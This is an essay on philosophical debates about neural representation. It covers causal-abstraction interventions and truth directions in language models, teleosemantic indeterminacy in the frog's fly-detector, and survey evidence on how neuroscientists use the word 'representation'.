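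Roughly, the result holds because the redescription can carry out the algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct state, so the redescription can act as a lookup table from each state to the values B1 and B2 should have for that input. After a swap, it has to map the new combination of values back to a network state. Some state leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, so the redescription can map the combination to that state.

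Sutter and colleagues then used small reversible neural networks, instead of rotations, to learn such redescriptions from data. With rotations, the equality algorithm had matched a trained network much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to indicate where in the network the computation happens. With the more flexible redescriptions, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed that apparent evidence. They also tested an untrained network with random settings, which cannot do the task and so falls outside the theorem, and the most complex redescription still scored over 80 per cent.

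They got similar results with language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Untrained models of every size matched it perfectly. Two small trained models also matched it to some degree, although neither had learned the task. Rotations approached a perfect score only in a fully trained model that could do the task.

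The learned redescriptions sometimes failed. One algorithm for the equality task copies the first item and then works out the answer in a single step. Its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of redescription, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of the reversible networks they used. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says that the required interventions could not be learned, but that seems true only of this algorithm. In the task with names, redescriptions trained on one set of names failed on a different set. If they had captured how the model itself keeps track of names, we would expect them to work on new ones.

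### Which redescriptions to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, or at most *linear* redescriptions, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Later stages can easily read a weighted sum, which is also why neuroscientists use linear classifiers. But networks do not have to store everything this way. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a state and its position in the state's size. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn non-linear features in much larger models. Researchers may miss what a network does if they insist on linear redescriptions, but they can find almost anything if they drop the restriction. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and see no principled way out.

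*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem but denies that it is a disaster. Even a contorted redescription shows an experimenter exactly how to control the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. Whether the algorithm explains anything depends on whether it predicts what happens in new cases. Suppose we use the three-step algorithm to explain a child's success at the equality task with shapes and faces. If she can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, B2 meant at best *same among faces*, not *same* in general. Huang and colleagues (2025) have some evidence that causal variables support such predictions in language models. After locating these variables with linear redescriptions, they could better predict how models would do on altered versions of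 a task.

On this reply, lookup tables seem like cheating because they are useless for names or faces they don't contain. The choice of algorithm then depends partly on which new cases someone wants to predict.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that the linear restriction can also give misleading results. They imagine a model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are", with an added unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing further on. In simplified figures, this unit, *g*, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the value that decides the verb, *n*, is negative for "is" and positive for "are". "The man next to the counter" gives *g* = −1 and *n* = −1, and "The woman next to the counter" gives *g* = 1 and *n* = −1. The same state can be described without loss by *g* and the difference *d* = *n* − *g*, which is 0 for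 the man. If the experimenter swaps in the woman's *g* and holds *d* at 0, *n* becomes 1 and the model says "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, but only because the experimenter's coordinates tie the two together.

They call such a finding a *parasite feature* and produced one for gender and verbs in a real language model. They also found a more worrying one in arithmetic, where researchers had a plausible algorithm in mind. A model adding 27 and 64 should carry a one and answer 91. If someone swaps in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, it should answer 81. Rotations had failed to find any state in Llama 3.1 that behaved like this, but a slightly more flexible linear redescription found one. When the researchers deleted the part of the state that contained it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the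 model barely relied on it to carry, though not proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten.

Better causal evidence can solve the problem of parasite features. The swaps measured some of the state's effects, and deleting the state measured others, which revealed the mistake. But even when all such tests agree, their results can be compatible with more than one account of what the state represents.

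### Which algorithm the network is meant to run

Suppose researchers have settled on an acceptable class of redescriptions, and a network trained on shapes and faces nearly matches the three-step algorithm. They perform 1,000 swaps (invented figures), and 990 turn out as predicted. In the other 10, the second pair was a grin and a grimace, and the network continued as though the faces matched. The researchers can then choose between two versions of step 2.

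| Step 2 sets B2 to 1 if | Swaps predicted correctly | What the network did with the grin and grimace |
|---|---|---|
| The expressions match | 990 | Misrepresented them as matching |
| The expressions match, or are a grin and a grimace | 1,000 | Represented them correctly |

The second version predicts the swaps more accurately. On the account of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it is also the algorithm the network strictly implements. To say that the network misrepresents the grin and the grimace, we have to prefer the first version, and accuracy alone could never justify that. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. If we used a complete copy of the network as the algorithm, it would predict every swap, and we would never find the network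 misrepresenting anything.

One might prefer the first version because it is simpler and may do better on untested expressions. The network may also be part of a larger system that treats the network's response to the grin and the grimace as a mistake and corrects it. This is the kind of error that matters on Buckner's theory.

Artificial networks are often trained on labelled examples. If the labels distinguish grins from grimaces, it is natural to say that the network was meant to tell them apart. But suppose a second team hired a careless labeller who marked grins and grimaces as matching, and training happened to produce an identical network. Every intervention would have the same result in both networks. Yet if both treated a grin and a grimace as matching, only the first would be making a mistake, judged by its training. Swampman is imaginary, but engineers can easily produce identical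 networks with different histories, since they can copy a network exactly in seconds.

### True, or widely asserted

The same choice arises in a dispute about language models, where more is at stake because people want to know whether a model's internal states reveal what it takes to be true. A common method is to feed a model many statements known to be true or false and look for a direction in its state space that separates the two. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2024) found such directions. When they shifted the model's state along them, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

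Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a direction found in this way may track something other than truth, such as whether people commonly believe the statement. They also tested two earlier methods for reading a model's beliefs and found that both failed in basic ways, for instance on negated statements.

A state might represent whether a statement is true or whether it is something people say. If the test statements are all like "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Peru", these two readings agree about every one of them. Intervening on the state does not separate the readings either. If shifting it makes the model answer yes to the statement about Peru, the model may now represent the statement as true, or it may represent it as something people say and answer yes because it repeats what people say.

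To distinguish the two readings, researchers can use statements that are either true or widely asserted, but not both. For example, the state might register "yes" for 70 of 100 popular misconceptions, such as that the colour red enrages bulls, and for 40 of 100 obscure truths. If it means *true*, it is wrong about 70 misconceptions and 60 truths, a total of 130 errors. If it means *widely asserted*, it is wrong about 30 misconceptions and 40 truths, a total of 70 errors.

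That seems to favour *widely asserted*, but a gullible person would have a similar record. He believes that red enrages bulls because everyone says so, and his belief is still about bulls because of how he uses it, such as by hiding his red jacket when he crosses a field. The corresponding test for a model is to look at which later processes use the state. The case for *true* improves if the state helps the model work out consequences, such as what to wear near a bull, and the case for *widely asserted* improves if it mainly helps the model imitate an internet forum.

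The two kinds of use also correspond to different training goals. Training a model only to predict text favors states that track what people tend to write, whether or not it is correct. Later training that rewards correct answers favors using the same state to track the truth. Many models have had both kinds of training, so their history supports both readings.

A third reading is that the state is about the answer the model is going to give. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, provide some indirect evidence for taking this seriously. They fitted a small part of a model's state to the model's own answers, without telling the method which answers were correct. On natural science questions, this part tracked the model's answers better than a part fitted to the correct answers did. This is unsurprising, since the two parts were fitted to different things, and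 the result does not concern truth directions as such. But a researcher who uses only questions the model gets right could not tell whether a state tracks the model's answer or the correct one. In a version trained for control, Muratore and Mathis also got the model to give whatever answer they chose on 94.8 per cent of new requests. This level of control is compatible with all three readings.

The parasite features raise a further doubt about any truth direction. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a direction that separates true statements from false ones might also push the model towards some unrelated output. In that case, shifting the state would change the answer from no to yes without drawing on anything the model normally uses to judge the statement. As with the carry, it would help to delete the direction and check what the model can still do.

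### Moving a state into another network

If content depended only on the pattern of activity, one might expect it to survive a move to a different network. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a small network to translate the internal states of one language model into those of another. For three pairs of models tested on 20 new questions, the translated state was closest to the receiving model's own state for the same question 45 to 50 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

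He then inserted translated states into the receiving model as it generated text. The prompt was only "Answer:", and he replaced the model's state at the end of the prompt with the translated state for a question it had never been shown. He counted a trial as a success if the resulting text resembled that question more than it resembled any of the other 19, measured by the receiving model's own states. As a control, he inserted the state for a different question.

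| From | To | Success with the right state | Success with the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the first pair showed an effect, with 7 successes in 30 trials and a corrected p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. AI systems wrote and ran the code, did the statistics and drafted the paper under one author's direction, and he reports no human peer review. The result is weak evidence for any general claim about moving states between networks.

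Cárdenas Piepereit noticed the most interesting result afterwards, without having planned to test for it. Even when a transfer counted as a success, the model usually did not answer the question. After receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", it wrote about the area of a triangle, and after receiving the state for a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. He concludes that the procedure transferred the vehicle but not the content.

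The vehicle and content could equally be described the other way round. The two models have different units and state spaces, so Phi-3 received a substitute for Qwen2's pattern, chosen because it resembled Phi-3's own state for the same question. If anything was preserved, it was a rough connection with a subject, since bicycle wheels and animal legs are both things one counts. The state in Phi-3 may have meant something like *how many of these does it have?*, in which case the model answered sensibly. Or it may have meant exactly the bicycle question, and the model, with only the word "Answer:" as its prompt, used it badly. The choice between these interpretations again depends on how much error we are willing to attribute to the model, and on whether we take its task after that prompt to be answering a particular question or just continuing with plausible text.

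## Determinate, indeterminate and pragmatic views of content

Suppose two researchers have the same complete record of a frog's cell. One says that the cell represents flies, and the other says that it represents small dark moving things. One of them may be right even though the record does not show which. Philosophers call this *underdetermination* by the evidence. Similarly, Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, although nobody can now find out how many. Or there may be no right answer, which philosophers call *indeterminacy*. For example, there may be no right answer about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, even if someone has counted every hair.

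Causal experiments cannot distinguish unknown content from indeterminate content, because the results would be the same either way. If the content is determinate but unknown, each of the 100 times the cell at the pond fired at a pellet either was a mistake or was not, whereas if it is indeterminate, the question of whether the cell made a mistake has no single answer. Pragmatists hold a third view, that the answer depends partly on what the scientists asking the question are trying to explain.

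### A single right content

Realists usually see the frog's case as like Caesar's. Their best argument starts from human thought. A diner who thinks there is a fly in her soup is wrong if it turns out to be a peppercorn, so her thought is about a fly and not just something small and dark. Something about her brain, surroundings or past must give her thought this content, and simpler animals may have some of it too. Realists can accept that a causal profile leaves the frog's content open, because they think the missing evidence lies in what selection favoured, what the animal learned or what it needs. The correct theory of content would explain how to weigh this evidence. Nobody has found that theory yet, but hard questions often take a long time to answer.

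Theorists of content lack an agreed test for their theories, which most sciences have. Astronomers with rival theories of planetary motion could agree on where Mars had to appear for a theory to pass. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, points out that the theorists who argue about the frog do not even agree on which content a successful theory should deliver. Contents are supposed to make sense of behaviour, so one possible test is how well they do that. *Fly* makes sense of the frog's snap, but *fly that is not poisonous* does so even better, and few people want that answer. Another possible test is whether contents reflect the distinctions an animal can draw, which favours *small dark moving thing*. The theorists' disagreement is largely about how to weigh these two demands against each other.

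### Several contents at once

Bergman thinks the best explanation of this stalemate is that the content of the frog's cell firing is indeterminate. The candidate contents fall along a scale from what the animal detects to what benefits it. Suppose 90 per cent of the small dark moving things at the pond are flies, which provide 1 unit of nourishment each, and the rest are pellets, which provide none. If the firing means *small dark moving thing*, it is always true at the pond but brings only 0.9 units on average. If it means *fly*, it is true 90 per cent of the time and brings 1 unit when true. Natural selection explains both why the cell responds to small dark moving things and why this led to meals, and gives no reason to rank one above the other.

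Bergman compares the frog's indeterminacy with vagueness. The word "bald" has no sharp boundary, but people can communicate with it because its vagueness is limited, and nobody would apply it to an electron. Saul Kripke described a far more destructive kind of indeterminacy, in which any record of how someone has used a word fits endlessly many rules for how to use it next. If a theory of meaning had that consequence, words would have no meaning at all. Bergman argues that the frog's indeterminacy is the mild kind. No frog ever benefited from snapping at a pellet as such, or at a distant helicopter, so neither is a candidate for what the frog's state represents. He imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence indeterminate between *there is a fly over there* and *there is a small dark moving thing over there*. The frog could still decide what to do.

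On his view, an indeterminate state has several contents. Selection created two real norms for the cell, one to fire only at small dark moving things and the other to fire only at food. When the cell fires at a pellet, it conforms to the first and violates the second. Singling out one of these contents as "the content" is a choice about words.

A realist can object that disagreement is weak evidence that there is no fact, since people once disagreed about whether whales were fish even though whales had a determinate nature. But this example probably helps Bergman. Once everyone knew that whales breathe air and suckle their young, people only had to decide how to use the word "fish". The theorists who disagree about the frog mostly agree about its biology, so their remaining dispute may also be about how to use words.

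### Whether human beliefs escape

Bergman agrees with most theorists that human beliefs have determinate contents, so he has to show that the indeterminacy does not extend to them. His argument relies on *inferential engagement*, meaning how richly a state interacts with other states. In the simplest picture of the frog, one kind of stimulus causes the firing, which causes one kind of behaviour. A person's belief can result from many kinds of evidence and lead to many kinds of action. Bergman thinks this variety rules out the unwanted contents.

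Bergman points out that the belief that there is a chanterelle under a tree might come from seeing it, smelling it or hearing about it from a friend, so no single stimulus can be its content. Like Dretske, he also rejects a list of all the stimuli as the content, because learning keeps changing the list. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore a small dark moving thing if it has just heard the pop of an airgun. If the firing meant *small dark moving thing*, this frog would now be failing to register things it should, although it had become better at finding food. He concludes that the firing meant *fly*, or something edible, all along.

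Bergman mentions in a footnote, and sets aside, another possibility that Peter Schulte suggested to him. The content might have changed with the learning, from *small dark moving thing* to *small dark moving thing with no pop before it*. The frog would then be right both before and after learning. Schulte's suggestion deserves more than a footnote, because the argument that learning rules out lists of stimuli assumes that the content stays the same.

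Bergman then turns to the effects of beliefs. If a belief has many uses, its content must be a condition that matters to all of them, not just whatever makes one use succeed. He thinks the only such condition is the truth of the belief. We can test this on the chanterelle.

| Use of the belief | What has to be so for it to succeed |
|---|---|
| Cooking the mushroom | It is a chanterelle and nothing has contaminated it |
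| Winning a bet about what grows there | It is a chanterelle |
| Painting a picture of a chanterelle | It looks like a chanterelle |

Comparing cooking with the bet rules out *uncontaminated chanterelle*, the kind of over-specific content that troubles Millikan's theory, so the argument partly succeeds. But the painting needs only something that looks like a chanterelle, so that is the only condition all three uses require, and it is too weak. A condition that guaranteed success in all three would include the absence of contamination, which is too strong. To get *chanterelle*, we have to decide that the painting does not count as a normal use, and Bergman gives no rule for deciding this.

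Bergman might reply that the most important uses of a belief are inferences. The believer concludes that there is a fungus under the tree and that the soil is probably damp, and these conclusions are reliable only if the belief is true. This is a better answer, but it relies on the contents of the conclusions. Perhaps the contents of all a person's beliefs could fix one another, but that would need a separate argument. Bergman calls this part of his case somewhat impressionistic. It gives a good reason to expect less indeterminacy in people than in frogs, though people may still have some.

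### Motion and colour in one state

Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, also think that one state can have several contents, but they do not think nature alone could give a state those contents. Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two macaques watched a display of dots for 750 milliseconds. Some of the dots drifted left or right, and some were red or green. A cue told the monkey whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice. Across the whole population, though, the researchers found separate directions in the space of possible activity for motion, colour and choice.

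Two neurons could do this the way two units of the toy network carried B1 and B2. Neither neuron alone would reveal the motion or the colour, but the sum of their firing rates would give the motion and the difference would give the colour. Hacohen and Vishne conclude that one vehicle, the activity of the whole population, represents both motion and colour.

They next claim that representation is exclusive. A state that represents red does not represent *red or moving left*, since a green thing moving left would make only the second content true. They compare this with legal marriage in most countries, where being married to one person excludes being married to another. Someone could still be married to Ann under one country's law and to Beth under another's. Similarly, they argue, a state can have two contents only if each is relative to something, such as a function or a part of the monkey's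 task. The state may have both functions naturally, but it has them together. Only a researcher can attend to one and ignore the other, so they conclude that the researcher's interests help to determine the content.

The marriage example seems to count against the last step. The man is married to Ann under one law and to Beth under the other, whether or not anyone restricts attention to one country. Similarly, a state could represent motion relative to one function and colour relative to another without anyone choosing between them. If Hacohen and Vishne are right about exclusivity, a naturalist may have to give up the idea that such a state has a single content that is not relative to any function, but she does not have to accept that its contents depend on researchers.

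She could also deny that there is only one vehicle. The sum of the two rates can change while the difference stays the same, so she might count them as two vehicles in the same neurons. A population can represent both motion and colour without conflict, whereas *fly* and *small dark moving thing*, the candidates for what the frog's cell represents, are competing answers to a single question about what was there.

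Hacohen and Vishne limit their conclusion to the representations that neuroscientists talk about, and allow that human thoughts may have content of their own. Their conclusion would still cover the frog's cell, because they think neuroscience should have one account of representation for all cases.

### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that calling the toad's cells worm representations is a convenient gloss, and this view is part of her general account of computational neuroscience. She thinks a complete explanation of a capacity has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures involved, and the features of the normal surroundings that correlate with particular internal states. For example, David Marr's theory of vision includes a mechanism that computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which helps to locate sharp changes in brightness.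 Calling the mechanism an edge detector helps readers see why the computation matters, but Egan thinks it adds nothing to the explanation.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument that content is not part of the scientific theory itself. To be part of the theory, content would have to meet two conditions. First, scientists must use it to distinguish the states they study, so that a change of content would be a change in the system. Second, some natural relation must determine it, independently of what is convenient for researchers. Egan thinks both conditions fail. A circuit that computed Marr's function on signals from a microphone would do the same mathematics but have nothing to do with the edges of objects. And a researcher who writes that some cells represent *faces* could have written *face-like shapes* or *two dots above a curved line*,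 since all three correlate with the cells' activity. The researcher chooses *faces* because that is what readers care about.

This explains why scientists can be casual about content and still make progress. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond discusses what he calls the most stubborn objection to Egan's view, which Karen Neander and others have pressed. If being a representation is a trivial status that scientists confer for convenience, then Egan seems to agree with the eliminativists, who say that the brain contains no representations. If it is more than that, a realist can include whatever else it involves in her definition of representation. Egan can answer that she does not want to eliminate the gloss, because it is indispensable for relating the mathematics to what people wanted explained. But most realists want content to be more than indispensable for communication.

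### Whether content causes anything

Egan's position draws support from a worry that every realist has to face. When the frog's cell fires, its electrical activity drives the tongue, and it would apparently do so in the same way whether it meant *fly*, *pellet* or nothing at all. The vehicle's content therefore seems to play no causal role.

One response relies on *structural representations*, such as maps, which represent things by sharing their structure. On Paweł Gładziejewski's account, the vehicle must resemble its target in structure, and the resemblance must guide the user's actions. The vehicle must also be able to guide action when the target is not affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map to plan a walk in Tokyo, and the user must be able to detect errors. A map's layout helps determine what it represents and also affects where its user goes, so the same structure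 seems to contribute to both its content and its causal power. Redrawing the map to resemble the town more closely makes the user more likely to reach their destination.

Suppose the map stays the same but engineers move a street. A tourist follows the map, turns left and misses the museum. The lines on the paper affected her movements just as before, but whether she reached the museum also depended on what the lines stood for and where the streets were. Content can therefore help to explain why actions succeed or fail, even if it adds nothing to explaining why muscles move. That may be enough for realists, since we want to know why frogs catch flies as well as why their tongues shoot out. Egan would say that her record of which states go with which features already explains the successes.

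In 2018, the realists Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that neuroscientists had observed and manipulated neural representations, and that this should end the debate over whether they exist. Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, looks for structural representations in single neurons, in the maps that neurons form across the cortex and in the space of a population's possible activity. He concludes that none of them meets Gładziejewski's conditions. He also points out that a representation involves a relation between a vehicle and something else, so nobody could observe one by looking only at neurons.

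Facchin is right about the relation, but researchers do not look only at neurons. We see that one person is taller than another by looking at both, and researchers who study place cells watch the rat as well as its brain. His main conclusion is also narrower than his title suggests, because it concerns structural representations on one strict definition. That definition requires each part of the vehicle to correspond to just one part of the target, like a map on which no dot stands for both Paris and Rome. A brain that failed this test might still represent things in some other way.

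Richmond has a different objection to the argument from manipulation. Someone who stubs her toe on a tree has good evidence that the thing exists, but not that there is a well-defined property of being a tree. Likewise, stimulating neurons in MT shows that their activity is real and has effects, but not that being representations, or representing motion, is a further property of them that explains anything.

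### Shape cells and appearance cells

Heemskerk tries to refute Egan on her own terms, with a study in which content meets both of her conditions. He chooses Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and reduced the variation among the faces to 50 dimensions, 25 for shape, such as face width and eye height, and 25 for appearance, such as skin texture. Each cell responded to about six of these dimensions on average. Cells in one group of face patches responded mainly to shape, and cells in a patch further along responded mainly to appearance.

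Both kinds of cell computed the same function, a *dot product*, or weighted sum. Suppose a face were described by only two numbers, 2 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights of 1 and 0 would give 2, and a cell with weights of 0 and 1 would give 5. Heemskerk argues that Chang and Tsao therefore could not have distinguished the cells by the function they compute. They could not have used location either, since each area contained some cells of the other kind, so they distinguished the cells by content.

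Egan can reply that the toy cells compute different functions, since one returns the first number and the other returns the second. Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that the mathematics does not determine the weights, which make sense only in relation to the facial features they correspond to. But Egan already includes such correspondences in her explanation, as facts about what correlates with what. The example shows that an account of the cells has to mention the outside world, and Egan does not deny this.

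Heemskerk's better argument is that too many things occur together for co-occurrence to settle what a neuron represents. Faces usually come with hands, but hands play no part in recognizing a face. He proposes to narrow the candidates by asking what the rest of the brain can decode. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but every later neuron responds to any rate above 50 as it would to 50. A researcher can read the difference from the recording, but the animal cannot, so the difference can't be part of what the neuron represents for the animal. This constraint comes from the brain rather than the researcher's convenience, as Egan's second condition requires. Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode. They reconstructed a face from about 200 cells and proposed that the brain does something similar, but this still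 needs testing.

He also imagines faces becoming flat and each giving off its own sound, with the cells now responding to the sound. The animal would either stop recognizing faces or recognize them by a different process. A change in content would therefore be a change in the system, as Egan's first condition requires. The argument works for shape and sound because they affect the senses differently, but not for *fly* and *small dark moving thing*, because a researcher can replace one with the other without any change in the frog.

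Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy in such cases, provided that the candidate contents pick out the same phenomena for the purposes of the explanation. He also thinks that *face* is only a gloss on these cells, because Chang and Tsao gave a technical definition of shape but not of faces. His defence therefore secures a role for some carefully defined contents, but not for many that scientists mention in passing.

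### Using the world as a model of the brain

Richmond thinks philosophers should stop asking what a representation is and ask what scientists gain by thinking in terms of representations. He answers that this way of thinking lets them use the structure of one thing as a model of another. Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She will do better if she treats its voltages as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, because she can then use logic to predict what the machine will do. Historians studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical positions, describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon for the same reason.

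A mouse that has wandered away from its nest often returns by an efficient route. The distances and directions it has travelled determine that route, so the geometry of its journey is a good model of what its brain has to compute. When neuroscientists call certain cells representations of distance and direction, they specify which parts of the brain should match which parts of the geometry.

On this account, calling something a misrepresentation usually marks it as something that departs from the model and that researchers may set aside, much as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect if it does not fit the ideal form. Whether the face area's response to a socket counts as an error therefore depends on whether researchers are modelling how people recognize faces or how the area responds to shapes.

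Richmond denies that this leaves scientists free to say what they like. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with the direction the mouse intends to turn as well as with its location. But it correlates with the intended turn only because mice drift to one side before turning, so location gives the simpler model. He compares representation to the category of fish, which is so varied that biologists tend to doubt any single property makes something a fish. Ecologists still make true claims about fish. Similarly, he thinks claims about neural representations can be true of the brain's causal structure without there being any special property of representing.

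This view fits much of what neuroscientists do, and it explains why they seldom wait for philosophers to settle questions about content. It is less helpful when two models do equally well. If *fly* and *small dark moving thing* each gave a good model of the frog's cell for some purpose, Richmond would see nothing left to decide. A realist will object that a frog that fills its stomach with pellets has gone wrong in some way even if nobody is modelling it. Richmond could reply that biologists can describe the harm without mentioning content, since the frog goes hungry whatever its cell represented. That reply works well for frogs, but a diner who mistakes a peppercorn in her soup for a fly seems to be wrong about the soup, as well as responding badly to it.

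### A survey of researchers

If content depends even partly on scientists' purposes, it matters how scientists use the word "representation". Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed this use in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They recruited participants by email and online advertising, and 736 people, including neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, completed the survey. Participants read short descriptions of experiments on how the brain responds to faces and other things, then rated their agreement with six descriptions of the result on a seven-point scale. Three implied that the brain activity stood for something (it represents faces, is about them or identifies them), two were causal (it responds to faces or processes them), and one described it as carrying information.

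| Study | What the researchers read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recordings came from a single neuron or from a whole area | No sign that either counted more readily as representing |
| 2 | The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | This mattered to psychologists, with no evidence that it mattered to neuroscientists |
| 3 | The area's activity merely went with faces, or the area also belonged to a network for recognizing them | No difference |
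| 4 | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Reluctance to say that it misrepresented the house |

Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat the six descriptions alike and would be willing to say that the brain had misrepresented the house. Both predictions failed. According to their summary for *The Brains Blog*, participants found the causal and informational descriptions more applicable than the others, and on average neither accepted nor rejected the claim that the activity represented faces. Responses differed little between disciplines. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, and also confused, since people who will not speak of misrepresentation seem to treat representations like smoke, which means fire but cannot be wrong about it.

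The participants' answers have other possible explanations. A reader of the blog suggested that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before saying that it made a mistake, and a co-author replied that the data could not rule this out. Participants may also have wanted to know more before saying that the area represents something. They had read that some activity was correlated with faces, and anyone who thinks that a representation must also have effects would be right to choose the middle of the scale. Study 3 is some evidence against this explanation, because adding a description of a network made no difference to the answers, although such a description is not evidence from an intervention.

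Richmond's 2023 commentary on the survey argues that scientists use concepts for more than sorting things into categories. Engineers use the mathematics of fluids to study traffic jams, but they would be puzzled if asked to rate the statement that traffic is a fluid. Their ratings would be little evidence of whether the mathematics helped them. To find out what "representation" does for neuroscience, a researcher would have to test what scientists can predict or design with the concept and without it.

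Favela and Machery mention reforming or eliminating the concept of representation, but think both are unlikely to succeed. They suggest that scientists might instead live with its vagueness, as biologists have with that of the concept of a gene. According to The Transmitter's (2025) introduction to a podcast, they argue in a later article that using the term in slightly different ways may help people in different disciplines communicate.

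If all 736 participants had strongly agreed that the area represented faces, we would know that they used the word "represented" in the same way. A realist who thought that the area represented anything with the layout of a face could still say that they were all mistaken. Richmond would also want more than their agreement, since he thinks an attribution of content is justified by leading to good models of the brain.
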